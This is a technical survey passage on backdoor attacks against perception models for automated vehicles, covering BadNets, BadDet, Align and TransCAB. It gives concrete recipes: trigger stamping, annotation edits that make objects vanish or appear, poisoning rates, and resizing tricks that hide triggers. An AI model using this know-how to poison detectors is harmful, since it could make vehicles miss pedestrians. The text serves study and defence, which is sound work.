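# Backdoor attacks on object detection, segmentation, LiDAR and sensor-fusion models

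## How poisoned training data plants a backdoor in a perception model

In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters some of a machine-learning model's training data, or the training run itself. The finished model behaves normally until a chosen pattern, called the trigger, appears in its input, and then it gives the answer the attacker wanted. Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. Automated vehicles use more complicated models to turn camera images, and often data from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, into a list of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Kim and Kaur (2024) point out in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* that the software that steers and brakes works mostly from this list, not from the raw sensor data. A false entry can therefore lead to an emergency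 stop, and a missing one to a collision.

### BadNets

Most later work builds on the experiment in *BadNets*, where Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started with 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They copied some of the photographs and pasted a small picture onto the bottom of the sign in each copy. The picture was a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, about the size of a Post-it note. If the copy showed a stop sign, they changed its label to "speed limit". They then trained a standard network, Faster R-CNN, on the originals and the altered copies together, without changing its architecture.

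A network trained without poisoned data classified 90.0% of clean signs correctly on average. The backdoored networks scored 89.3% (yellow square trigger), 87.1% (bomb) and 90.2% (flower). They classified stop signs carrying the trigger as speed-limit signs 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the time, respectively. A customer who checked only average accuracy on clean photographs would have had little reason to reject any of the three. But the bomb network's accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 76.3%, down from 88.3% for the unpoisoned network, which a customer who checked each class might have noticed.

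Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that a digitally trained trigger can work on a physical object, but not how often it does.

In one backdoored network, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was in the picture. Training had in effect taught the network to detect the sticker. Some of this survived retraining of the final layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while a network that started from clean weights scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor still lowered accuracy on signs with the trigger, but it no longer reliably controlled the output.

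### Why the model learns both tasks

Training adjusts a model's weights, written θ, to make its average error on the training set as small as possible. If the set contains clean samples $D_c$ and poisoned samples $D_b$, $N$ in all, the quantity to minimise splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)\;+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_b}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)\Big]$$

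Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's output for input $x$, $y$ is the label in the training set, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a mismatch between them. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) uses essentially this split and treats the two sums as a clean task and a backdoor task. The training algorithm has no access to the split. It minimizes the total over all samples, which can get very low only if the model does well on both tasks. The two tasks hardly conflict because the trigger separates them. A stop sign is labeled "stop" without the sticker and "speed limit" with it, and a large network has enough capacity to learn both rules.

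The backdoor task is also easier to learn than the clean one, because clean stop signs vary in angle, light and distance, while the poisoned samples share one pattern and one label. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with nine different attacks. In all nine, the error on poisoned samples fell faster than the error on clean ones, and in six it was almost zero after two passes through the data. They also ran six attacks at lower poisoning rates. With 0.5% of the training images poisoned, four of the six reached an attack success rate of nearly 100% (here, the share of triggered images that the model puts in the attacker's class). *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) ties this to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to first learn the simplest feature that predicts the label.

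There is now some theory for how cheap this can get. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solved a toy model exactly: a single artificial neuron that separates two classes of random data,

$$f(x)=w^{\top}x+\tfrac{\beta}{2}(u^{\top}x)^2+c .$$

The attacker poisons a share π of one class, using a trigger of strength α. If the neuron has only its linear part, the poison slightly shifts an average, and the trigger strength needed for a given success rate grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$. If the neuron also has the squared term and its direction $u$ points along the trigger, as training tends to make it, the neuron contains a dedicated trigger detector and the required strength grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$. An attacker using a hundredth of the poison therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong in the linear case and about 3.2 times as strong in the other. In both cases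 clean accuracy changes only by a term of order $\pi^2$, which is negligible for small π. Networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 showed the same gap between models that learn their own features and models that do not. These are all classification tasks, though, and an object detector has more to learn.

### From one label to many boxes

Faster R-CNN is a detector, so it locates objects as well as classifying them, but Gu and colleagues changed only the class labels and left every bounding box in place. An attacker can manipulate much more of a detector's output than the labels.

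For a camera detector, an image's annotation is a list with one row per object. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) writes a row as $[c, a_1, b_1, a_2, b_2]$, where $c$ is the class and $(a_1, b_1)$ and $(a_2, b_2)$ are the box's top-left and bottom-right corners. The detector returns rows of the same kind, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. It usually proposes several boxes for the same object, so non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box and discards those that overlap it. Many detectors run this step separately for each class, so one object can end up with two boxes, say "car" and "person". An attack may therefore add a wrong detection without removing the right one, and *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) found that this often happened in earlier attacks. Some newer detectors skip this step, including YOLOv10, part of a widely used family of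 fast detectors, which learns to return a single box per object (*Ultralytics YOLO26*, 2026).

Researchers judge whether a predicted box is correct by its intersection over union (IoU) with the annotated box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a car's annotated box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and a predicted box of the same size is shifted 20 pixels to the right, the boxes share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. With a shift of 40 pixels, it drops to 3,000 / 7,000, or 0.43. A common threshold is 0.5, so the first box would count as a detection and the second as a false alarm.

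The standard accuracy score, mean average precision (mAP), builds on that test. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence a box needs to count raises recall but usually lowers precision, and plotting precision against recall as this cutoff changes gives a curve. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) defines average precision as the area under this curve for one class, and mAP as its mean over all classes. Some papers compute mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The COCO benchmark is stricter and averages it over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 (*Object Detection in Aerial Images in Scarce Data Regimes*, 2023), so scores under the two conventions are not comparable. Clean mAP is measured on images without a trigger. A backdoored detector can score well on it for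 the same reason a backdoored model can pass the accuracy check in BadNets, because the test images never activate the backdoor.

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes, so a two-megapixel street scene gets two million labels. IoU then compares regions of pixels rather than rectangles. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) treats segmentation backdoors as a separate problem because the network makes a decision for each pixel and those decisions depend on the surrounding context.

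LiDAR changes the input as well. The sensor returns a point cloud, a set of points that each have three coordinates and the strength of the reflection. Zhou and Tuzel (2017), in *VoxelNet*, put a typical scan at about 100,000 points. Their detector divides the space around the vehicle into small blocks called voxels, 20 centimetres across and 40 high for car detection, and more than 90% of them are empty. Lang, Vora and colleagues (2018), in *PointPillars*, group the points into vertical columns instead, each standing on a 16-centimetre square of ground, and about 97% of these pillars are empty. Both detectors return boxes in three dimensions, with seven numbers apiece: three for position, three for size and one for heading. (Some vehicles use a network that merges camera and LiDAR features before it decides anything.)

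An attacker can paint a trigger onto a photograph by changing pixel values, but moving the existing points in a point cloud would mean changing the shape of the real objects that reflected the laser. *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by adding a cluster of points like the one an ordinary object, such as a cardboard box, would produce. The detector's own processing can discard part of a very dense trigger before it reaches the network. PointPillars, for example, keeps at most 100 points per pillar, chosen at random when there are more.

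### Why there is no single label to flip

In a classifier, dirty-label poisoning (poisoning that also falsifies the annotations) means swapping one class name for another. In an annotated driving scene, the attacker can make at least five kinds of edit: delete, add, move, resize or relabel a box. These edits affect the model differently, and the training procedure for Zhou and Tuzel's VoxelNet shows why. VoxelNet covers the scene with template boxes called anchors. An anchor becomes a training example of "car" if its IoU with an annotated car is above 0.6, and an example of background if its IoU with every annotated car is below 0.45. One part of the loss measures errors in this classification, and another measures errors in position, size and heading.

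If the attacker deletes a car's box, the anchors around the visible car become training examples of background. Adding a box around a trigger on an empty road turns background anchors into examples of "car". In a detector with several classes, changing a box's class label affects only the classification part of the loss. Slightly moving or resizing a box keeps the class correct, but the box-regression part of the loss then trains the model to predict the wrong position or size. Segmentation labels have no boxes, so the attacker hides a car by relabelling all of its pixels as something else, such as road.

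Dunnett and colleagues note that most detectors either have an explicit background class or treat a box with low scores for every class as background, so deleting an object amounts to flipping its label to "background". The same mechanism therefore covers deletion and renaming, but not moving or resizing, because a change in position or size is not a change of class.

Some edits are also easier for a person to spot than others. Zhang and colleagues concede that a vehicle without a box looks suspicious to anyone who inspects the training scan. A slightly shrunken box should be harder to notice, though it presumably does less damage.

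### What the attacker controls

Published attacks require very different levels of access. If an attack succeeds when the attacker controls the whole training process, that is poor evidence of what someone could do who can only leave an object by the roadside.

The least demanding attack requires control of only the scene. The attacker places an object where a data-collection vehicle will drive past, the vehicle's sensors record it, and annotators label the scene correctly. In *Mirage*, Parsons and Li (2026) argue that this threat applies to LiDAR detectors, using an object that appears on a small fraction of the recorded cars. However, their experiments were digital. They inserted the object's points into scans from a public dataset and leave open whether the physical version works.

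The experiments therefore assume an attacker with more access, who can edit the recorded sensor data, for instance by compromising the channel through which a third party distributes a dataset. Such an attacker is not limited to triggers that can be built or mounted on a car. If the annotations are left unchanged, this is still a clean-label attack, and someone checking the labels against the scene will find no errors.

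An attacker who also controls the annotations can use all the edits described above. Chan and colleagues assume an attacker who releases a poisoned dataset on the internet and has no part in the training. Zhang and colleagues consider companies that collect scans from owners of self-driving cars, with boxes the owners have drawn themselves. They also assume that the attacker knows the architecture of the victim's detector and can train a surrogate model, a stand-in on which to design the attack. Parsons and Li find it implausible that an attacker could control the annotations, because companies that annotate in house don't give outsiders access, and reviewers of crowd-sourced labels look for this sort of mismatch. The objection seems right for a large company with its own labelling team, but it is weaker for a small developer who trains on a public dataset exactly as downloaded.

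An attacker is in the strongest position when they control the training run or pretrained weights that someone else will build on. In BadNets, the customer sends a network design and data to an outside trainer, gets weights back and can check only their accuracy. The customer might instead download pretrained weights. When Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pretrained models, they found one model whose file did not match its published checksum, and none of the 24 user comments mentioned it. Dunnett and colleagues assume an attacker who controls training and adds a term to the loss that penalises the detector for recognising a triggered object correctly. They justify this stronger assumption partly by their finding that poisoned data alone does not reliably plant backdoors in detectors.

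Whatever access the attacker had during training, they still have to put the trigger in front of the deployed vehicle's sensors or wait for it to appear there.

### Backdoors and adversarial objects

A sticker can also fool a model that nobody has tampered with. An adversarial object is a pattern or shape that an attacker computes to exploit such a model's errors and places in the scene at test time. Gu and colleagues compare these inputs to bugs in a non-malicious program, and give the example of stickers that Evtimov and colleagues designed to make an untampered network misread stop signs. The designer of an adversarial object has to use a pattern the model is already weak against, which often looks odd, whereas a backdoor attacker picks the pattern first and trains the model to respond to it, so a plain Post-it note can work. Retraining from scratch on trustworthy data removes a backdoor,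 but an adversarial object may work just as well on the new model.

Researchers can tell the two apart by showing the same trigger to a clean model. BadNets includes this control for a version of the attack in which the yellow square was meant to cause any wrong classification. The square lowered the clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0% and the backdoored network's from 86.4% to 1.3%, so the square did some harm by itself, but most of the backdoored network's drop came from the poisoning. Seddik and Seddik make the same distinction in their theory. A trigger that happens to point from one class towards the other pushes inputs across a clean classifier's boundary without any poisoning, so they do not count it as a backdoor.

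The distinction is harder to draw when the attacker optimises the trigger on a surrogate model. Parsons and Li shape their cluster of points until a clean surrogate detector confidently reports a car at that spot, and other clean detectors may do the same. For such a trigger, a high success rate on the poisoned model is informative only when compared with the same trigger's success rate on a clean model.

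## BadDet: making objects appear, vanish or change class

In BadNets, the attacker changed only class names. *BadDet* (Chan et al., European Conference on Computer Vision workshop, 2022) was the first systematic study of what an attacker can do by changing a detector's whole annotation list, including the boxes. Researchers still use its attacks as the baseline for new ones.

All four of its attacks follow one recipe. The attacker chooses a target class ("person" in nearly all the experiments), stamps a trigger onto some of the training images, and edits the annotations of those images to suit the goal. The victim then trains a detector on the full set in the usual way. Stamping is a weighted average of two pictures:

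$$x_{\text{poisoned}}=\alpha\otimes x_{\text{trigger}}+(1-\alpha)\otimes x$$

Here $x$ is the original image, ⊗ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and α is the trigger's opacity. Chan and colleagues used a small chessboard with α = 0.5. Over a grey road pixel of brightness 100 (out of 255), a white square gives 0.5 × 255 + 0.5 × 100 = 177.5, and a black square gives 50. With α = 0.1, the values would be 115.5 and 90, and the pattern would be hard to see in a busy photograph.

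### One annotation file, four edits

Suppose a street photograph has three annotated objects, written in the row format introduced above (class, top-left corner, bottom-right corner):

- [car, 60, 220, 220, 320]
- [person, 420, 170, 460, 290]
- [bicycle, 500, 230, 580, 290]

For an appearance attack, which Chan and colleagues call object generation, the attacker wants the detector to see a person on the empty road between the car and the pedestrian. They stamp a 30 × 30 pixel trigger with its top-left corner at (300, 200), which puts its centre at (315, 215). Then they add a "person" box around the same centre. If the box is 60 pixels wide and 120 high, it extends 30 pixels to each side and 60 up and down, so its corners are (285, 155) and (345, 275). In general, for a trigger of size $W_t \times H_t$ at $(a,b)$ and a false box of size $W_b \times H_b$, the added row is

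$$\Big[t,\; a+\tfrac{W_t-W_b}{2},\; b+\tfrac{H_t-H_b}{2},\; a+\tfrac{W_t+W_b}{2},\; b+\tfrac{H_t+H_b}{2}\Big]$$

where $t$ is the target class. The trigger's position is random in each image, so the detector can't simply learn to expect a person in one part of the picture.

The other three goals need no new box. The table shows what happens to the same file in each case.

| Goal | Where the trigger goes | Annotations after the edit |
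|---|---|---|
| Appearance (object generation) | Random position, here (300, 200) | All three original rows, plus [person, 285, 155, 345, 275] |
| Regional misclassification | Top-left corner of every box that is not a person: (60, 220) and (500, 230) | [person, 60, 220, 220, 320], [person, 420, 170, 460, 290], [person, 500, 230, 580, 290] |
| Global misclassification | Once, in the top-left corner of the image: (0, 0) | The same three rows as for regional misclassification |
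| Disappearance | Top-left corner of every person's box: (420, 170) | [car, 60, 220, 220, 320], [bicycle, 500, 230, 580, 290] |

The two misclassification attacks produce identical annotations and differ only in how they place triggers in the image. In the regional attack, each relabelled object carries its own trigger. In the global attack, the detector has to associate a trigger in the far left corner with objects elsewhere in the image, such as a bicycle on the right. Chan and colleagues expected this to be harder to learn.

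BadDet tested two detectors that were standard at the time. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them, while YOLOv3 predicts boxes and classes in a single pass. The training data came from PASCAL VOC, which has everyday photographs with 20 object classes, and the larger COCO, which has 80 classes. Both datasets contain cars, bicycles and people, but neither is a driving dataset.

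For the appearance attack, Chan and colleagues poisoned 10% of the images with a 9 × 9 pixel trigger, and the false person measured 30 × 60 pixels. For the disappearance attack, they poisoned 20% of the images with a 29 × 29 pixel trigger. They poisoned 30% for each of the two misclassification attacks, using a 29 × 29 pixel trigger for the regional attack and a 49 × 49 pixel trigger for the global one. These rates are percentages of images, and one poisoned image can contain several triggers.

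### Scoring against two sets of labels

Average precision compares a detector's output with labels treated as correct, which for a triggered image can be either the attacker's labels or the true ones. Chan and colleagues put triggers into all the test images and scored the detector's output against both sets of labels separately.

If a regional attack makes the detector report the car in the example as a person, the detection is correct under the attacker's labels. Under the true labels, it is a false positive for "person" and a missed car. A successful attack therefore gives a high average precision for "person" under the attacker's labels and a low one under the true labels. For disappearance attacks, only the true labels are useful, because the attacker's labels contain no people to detect.

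Suppose the detector returns two boxes for the car, one "person" and one "car". The attacker's labels for a misclassification attack contain a single class, so the score under those labels ignores the leftover "car" box. Under the true labels, that box counts as a car correctly found. Of these scores, only the mAP over all classes under the true labels can therefore show that an object kept its right label and gained a wrong one.

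The attack success rate has a slightly different definition for each goal. In every case, a box counts only if its confidence and IoU are both above 0.5.

- For appearance, it is the number of "person" boxes generated on triggers, divided by the number of triggers.
- For both kinds of misclassification, it is the number of boxes that change to "person" because of the trigger, divided by the number of objects of other classes.
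- For disappearance, it is the number of "person" boxes that vanish, divided by the number of people.

A box also counts as vanished if its confidence drops from above 0.5 to below it, even slightly. Most of the drops were large, so this rule probably didn't exaggerate the disappearance attack's success much. Vanished boxes had an average confidence below 0.22, compared with more than 0.75 for people without a trigger.

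### What the attacks achieved

All figures in the table are percentages, and mAP and average precision (AP) use an IoU threshold of 0.5. VOC means the 2007 edition, except for the disappearance attack, for which Chan and colleagues combined the 2007 and 2012 editions.

| Attack | Detector, data | Clean mAP | "Person" AP, attacker's labels | "Person" AP, true labels | mAP, true labels | Attack success rate |
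|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Faster R-CNN, VOC | 69.6 | 89.1 | – | – | 98.1 |
| | Faster R-CNN, COCO | 38.6 | 70.8 | – | – | 95.4 |
| | YOLOv3, VOC | 78.7 | 90.1 | – | – | 98.3 |
| | YOLOv3, COCO | 54.1 | 81.2 | – | – | 95.8 |
| Regional misclassification | Faster R-CNN, VOC | 67.2 | 80.3 | 28.0 | 29.1 | 88.2 |
| | Faster R-CNN, COCO | 36.1 | 56.7 | 23.1 | 5.3 | 62.8 |
| | YOLOv3, VOC | 74.8 | 70.5 | 43.2 | 34.4 | 75.7 |
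| | YOLOv3, COCO | 53.4 | 59.6 | 24.5 | 9.8 | 59.4 |
| Global misclassification | Faster R-CNN, VOC | 66.4 | 59.6 | 58.0 | 57.3 | 61.5 |
| | Faster R-CNN, COCO | 35.3 | 37.5 | 32.5 | 16.9 | 47.4 |
| | YOLOv3, VOC | 73.2 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 54.1 | 75.7 |
| | YOLOv3, COCO | 52.4 | 51.8 | 30.3 | 24.3 | 48.5 |
| Disappearance | Faster R-CNN, VOC | 76.7 | – | 27.1 | 74.5 | 67.3 |
| | Faster R-CNN, COCO | 36.9 | – | 11.2 | 36.1 | 80.0 |
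| | YOLOv3, VOC | 78.2 | – | 51.0 | 77.0 | 55.3 |
| | YOLOv3, COCO | 53.9 | – | 32.1 | 53.5 | 57.4 |

The appearance attack worked almost every time, and the detectors assigned the false people an average confidence above 0.95. Regional misclassification worked well on VOC but less well on COCO. Chan and colleagues attribute the difference to COCO's many small objects, which the detector misses with or without a trigger. Each miss counts as a failed attack.

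The global attack's numbers are harder to believe. For Faster R-CNN on VOC, the trigger supposedly changed the predicted class of 61.5% of the other objects to person, yet mAP under the true labels fell only from 66.4 to 57.3. If all those objects had lost their correct box, mAP should have fallen much further. Most likely, many objects kept their correct box beside the false one, a duplication that Dunnett and colleagues later measured directly. For YOLOv3 on VOC, the regional and global attacks have the same success rate, 75.7%. Chan and colleagues write that the global attack always did worse than the regional one on the same detector and data, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

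In the disappearance rows, mAP under the true labels barely changes even though more than half of the people vanish, because mAP is an average over all classes. With Faster R-CNN on VOC, AP for "person" fell by 49.5 points, from 76.6 on clean images to 27.1. Spread over 20 classes, that is about 2.5 points of mAP, close to the actual fall of 2.2. On COCO, which has 80 classes, mAP fell even less.

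Chan and colleagues report that poisoned models lost less than 10% on clean images compared with unpoisoned ones. The loss seems to grow with the number of false labels. On VOC 2007, YOLOv3 had a clean mAP of 78.7 after the appearance attack, which adds one false label to a tenth of the images, and 73.2 after the global attack, which relabels every object in almost a third of them. On COCO, Redmon and Farhadi (2018) report 57.9 for their unpoisoned detector in *YOLOv3*, 3.8 to 5.5 points above the poisoned ones, but they used larger images, which raises accuracy. Dunnett and colleagues provide a fairer comparison because they trained clean and poisoned models under the same conditions. With BadDet's regional attack, clean mAP on COCO fell from 37.0 to 35.0 for Faster R-CNN, and, for two newer detectors, from 39.2 to 36.1 for FCOS and from 50.4 to 46.1 for DINO. These scores follow COCO's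 stricter convention, so they can't be compared directly with BadDet's own. A victim with no clean model for comparison could mistake a drop of two to four points for an unlucky training run.

Chan and colleagues also varied the attack settings one at a time, using Faster R-CNN on VOC. The results depended heavily on the poisoning rate but little on the trigger's appearance. Pictures of a Pokéball, the sun or a watermelon worked about as well as the chessboard. For every attack except disappearance, α could drop to 0.1 with little effect on the results, and a 5 × 5 trigger was enough for decent regional misclassification. Placing the trigger at random positions in both training and testing hardly changed the success rates, which were 88.3% for regional misclassification, 58.9% for global misclassification and 67.8% for disappearance. Dunnett and colleagues are therefore not quite right that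 all earlier attacks were tested at only one fixed position. Chan and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, which some of the backdoors survived, and proposed a defence called Detector Cleanse.

The global attack was much less successful when another group tried it. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) collected 1,456 photographs of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, and tried to make detectors classify every object as a truck. With 30% of the images poisoned, the best success rate on YOLOv3 was 28.9%, and the detector's F1 score on clean images, which combines precision and recall, fell from 94.2 to 80.1. Poisoning 40% raised the best success rate to 52.2% but lowered the F1 score to 71.5, a loss any developer would notice. The newer YOLOv10 was no easier to attack, and with 20% of the images poisoned the success rate never exceeded 10%.

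More damaging for the attack, the poisoned detectors in many cases misclassified clean cars and tanks as trucks about as often as triggered ones, or more often. Liezenga and colleagues suspect that the models had linked the "truck" label to ordinary features of cars and tanks, either instead of the patch or as well as it. That is plausible when the trigger sits far from the objects. If the network doesn't connect the two, the poisoned data only gives it a large number of wrong labels. The result suggests that BadDet's original numbers depend heavily on the setting, but it doesn't refute them, because the dataset was small and the patch was different.

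### Why vanishing is harder to teach than appearing

With a 9 × 9 trigger and a tenth of the training images poisoned, the appearance attack succeeded on at least 95% of triggers. For the disappearance attack, Chan and colleagues used a trigger with ten times the area and poisoned twice as many images, but succeeded only 55% to 80% of the time. Dunnett and colleagues describe deleting an object as relabelling it "background". This is not simply the reverse of adding an object, because detectors learn differently from background than from objects.

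An added box gives the detector a class, a position and a size to predict, all tied to a pattern that looks the same every time. YOLOv3 starts from template boxes much like VoxelNet's anchors. Redmon and Farhadi explain that it trains the template assigned to an annotated object to predict whether there is an object, what class it is and where its edges are. A template without an assigned object learns only to predict "no object here". When the attacker deletes a person's row, the template that would have been assigned to that person gets only this training, as the templates over the sky and the road do in every image.

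Faster R-CNN may not receive this training signal at all. Most regions of a picture are background, so the second stage trains on a random sample of them, three for every region that contains an object, according to *Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* (2016). On any given pass through the data, the sample may leave out the region containing the person whose label was deleted.

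To make a person vanish, the trigger also has to override what the detector learned from thousands of correctly labelled people in the clean images. Nearly all of the person's pixels are still visible, so most of the evidence in the box still points to "person". A trigger that makes an object appear on an empty road has no such evidence to outweigh. When Chan and colleagues showed the same triggers to unpoisoned detectors, fewer than 5% of people vanished, so any further disappearances have to come from the backdoor.

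Crowded scenes make the attack harder. *Mask-based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) points out that when two people overlap, a trigger stamped on one may also lie partly inside the other's box. If the attacker deletes only the first person's box, the detector learns from the same pixels both to ignore a person with the trigger and to report one. The paper adds a "chaining algorithm" to handle such overlaps.

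The disappearance attack is also limited by how many images contain the target class, since an attacker can delete a person only from an image that has one. The appearance attack can add a false box to any image. When Chan and colleagues switched the target class from "person" to the much rarer "sheep", the appearance attack still succeeded 98.7% of the time. The disappearance attack poisoned only 1% of the images, and its success rate fell to 37.2%. The poisoning rate and the target class changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but an attacker who wants a rare object to vanish would face both.

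Disappearance is not always the hardest goal. With Faster R-CNN on COCO, it succeeded more often (80.0%) than regional misclassification (62.8%), although the disappearance rate covers only people and the misclassification rate covers all other objects.

### Making any object vanish

BadDet's disappearance attack removes one chosen class. At about the same time, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection*, set out to make a detector miss any object that carries the trigger, whatever its class. They write each annotation as a centre, a width, a height and a class, and their edit is

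$$[\hat{x},\hat{y},w,h,c]\;\rightarrow\;[\hat{x},\hat{y},0,0,c].$$

The row stays in the file with its class, but its box has no area and therefore has an IoU of zero with any other box. A detector that matches its templates by IoU should then treat the object as background, much as if the row were gone. Luo and colleagues argue that human reviewers would not find this suspicious because annotators often miss objects, especially in crowded pictures.

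They poisoned 5% of the objects in COCO. The trigger was a white patch in the middle of the object, a tenth as wide and as high as its bounding box, so it covered 1% of the box. For testing, they put the patch on every object. The scores below are mAP under COCO's stricter convention.

| Detector | Unpoisoned, clean images | Unpoisoned, triggered images | Poisoned, clean images | Poisoned, triggered images |
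|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 35.2 | 36.9 | 10.6 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 40.0 | 35.7 | 39.0 | 7.7 |
| TOOD | 41.7 | 39.2 | 41.1 | 13.5 |

Poisoning lowered mAP on clean images by at most one point. The white patches lowered mAP by 2.2 to 4.3 points on detectors without a backdoor, because they cover part of the object, and by 26 to 31 points on poisoned detectors. Three other patterns gave similar results on Faster R-CNN, with mAP on triggered images between 8.8 and 10.4. A higher poisoning rate strengthened the attack and lowered accuracy on clean images.

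Luo and colleagues also printed the patch, stuck it on objects such as a pair of scissors and a mobile phone, and filmed them with an iPhone. The poisoned Sparse R-CNN missed the objects with the patch but detected those without it. The paper gives a few examples but no success rate, so, like the Post-it note test in BadNets, this test shows that a physical trigger can work but not how often.

The digital result looks stronger than BadDet's, with less poisoned data and no restriction to one class, but mAP measures disappearance only indirectly. It also falls when a detector finds an object but draws the box badly, reports it twice or gets the class wrong. Dunnett and colleagues counted vanished objects one by one. On some detectors, they found far fewer than these scores suggest, along with stray boxes beside the objects, which they trace to the zero-size annotations.

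## Detector backdoors with clean annotations, whole-scene effects and everyday triggers

Anyone who compares BadDet's poisoned annotations with the images can spot the attack. The patch is also visible, and it affects only one object except in the global attack. Later attacks remove one or more of these limits, but often add other requirements, such as control of the training run.

### Teaching the detector that a trigger means background

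Detectors learn about background from every training image, although nobody annotates it. Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Attacking by Aligning*, realised that an attacker can therefore change what a detector learns about background by altering pixels alone. Their disappearance attack, which later papers call Align, works like this:

1. The attacker pastes five small patches of random noise onto each poisoned image. The patches go in random places outside every annotated box, and the annotations stay as they were.
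2. The victim trains a detector as usual. A YOLO detector divides the picture into a grid and gives each template box $j$ in cell $i$ a confidence $C_{ij}$ that it contains an object. For templates with no annotated object, the target is zero, so the loss includes the term

$$\lambda\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{without object}}(C_{ij}-0)^2 .$$

The patches appear only in such places during training, so the detector learns to associate them with a confidence of zero. At test time, the attacker puts the patch in the middle of a car or a person. The confidence there drops sharply, and the detector misses the object.

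The detector links the patch to background and not to any one class, so the patch, unlike BadDet's, can hide any kind of object.

In an appearance attack, the attacker pastes the patch in the middle of every object of a target class. Cheng and colleagues chose hair dryers, which appear in about 190 (0.16%) of COCO's training images. Each hair dryer keeps its correct box, but the detector learns to associate the patch with hair dryers and later reports one wherever the patch lies on empty background. They also tried toasters and scissors as target classes. An attacker targeting driving systems would want "person" or "car", and would have to paste the patch into far more images to cover every example.

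In the table, the success rate of a disappearance attack is the share of triggered objects that the detector misses, and the success rate of an appearance attack is the share of triggers that produce a false box. All figures are percentages, and mAP follows COCO's stricter convention.

| Detector | Images poisoned for disappearance | Disappearance success | Same trigger, clean model | Appearance success | Clean mAP without poisoning | Clean mAP after disappearance poisoning |
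|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 10 | 93.5 | 6.6 | 99.1 | 44.3 | 43.6 |
| YOLOv8 | 10 | 85.9 | 2.5 | 96.3 | 53.9 | 53.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 100 | 77.0 | 2.5 | 91.9 | 40.3 | 40.1 |
| DETR | 100 | 50.7 | 1.6 | 94.2 | 39.9 | 39.1 |

The paper's headline result is for disappearance attacks on YOLOv3, which succeed 92.6% of the time with 5% of the images poisoned, but only 43.9% of the time with 1% poisoned. For Faster R-CNN and DETR, a detector built on the transformer architecture, Cheng and colleagues put patches on every training image and still got weaker results. An attacker who has to do that is unlikely to go unnoticed. Faster R-CNN's resistance may come from the sampling described earlier, which can leave out many of the patches.

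The disappearance attack also took effect somewhat faster than the appearance attack. On YOLOv3, its success rate was already high after one pass through the data. Cheng and colleagues suspect that a noise patch resembles the simple textures of walls, sky and water, so a network easily classifies it as background. That fits with BadDet's difficulties in getting a visible person classified as background.

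The test conditions favoured the attack. An object counted only if the same model had detected it correctly without the trigger and it was at least five times as wide and as high as the patch. For a 30 × 30 pixel patch, that means at least 150 × 150 pixels, which excludes distant pedestrians. Dunnett and colleagues later showed failures with both fixed-size and scaled triggers. Cheng and colleagues tested their COCO-trained detector on BDD100K, a set of real driving images, and reported success rates of 97.5% for disappearance and 91.2% for appearance, but they pasted those triggers in digitally.

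### A T-shirt hidden by image resizing

Align leaves the annotations correct but covers the training images with noise patches. In *TransCAB* (2022), Hua Ma and colleagues kept the annotations correct and also hid the trigger. The trigger was an ordinary blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, and the detector was supposed to miss anyone wearing it.

The attack exploits how training software shrinks photographs to the network's input size, for example 416 × 416 pixels. Common shrinking methods ignore many pixels. If the photograph is five times as wide and as high as the input, linear interpolation uses at most 4 of every 25. An attacker can adjust just the pixels that are used, making a large picture that looks ordinary but becomes a different picture when shrunk.

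The attacker starts with a small photograph $T$ of a scene that includes someone in the T-shirt, and makes a larger copy $S$ with that person erased. The attacker then looks for the smallest change Δ to the large copy that solves

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|\Delta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\mathrm{scale}(S+\Delta)-T\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

The constraint keeps every pixel of the shrunken image within ε of the original photograph. A reviewer sees the large image, in which every object has its proper box, while the network trains on the small one, in which the person in the T-shirt has no box. The attack is therefore clean-label to the reviewer, but it gives the network the same kind of poison as BadDet, a visible person with a deleted annotation.

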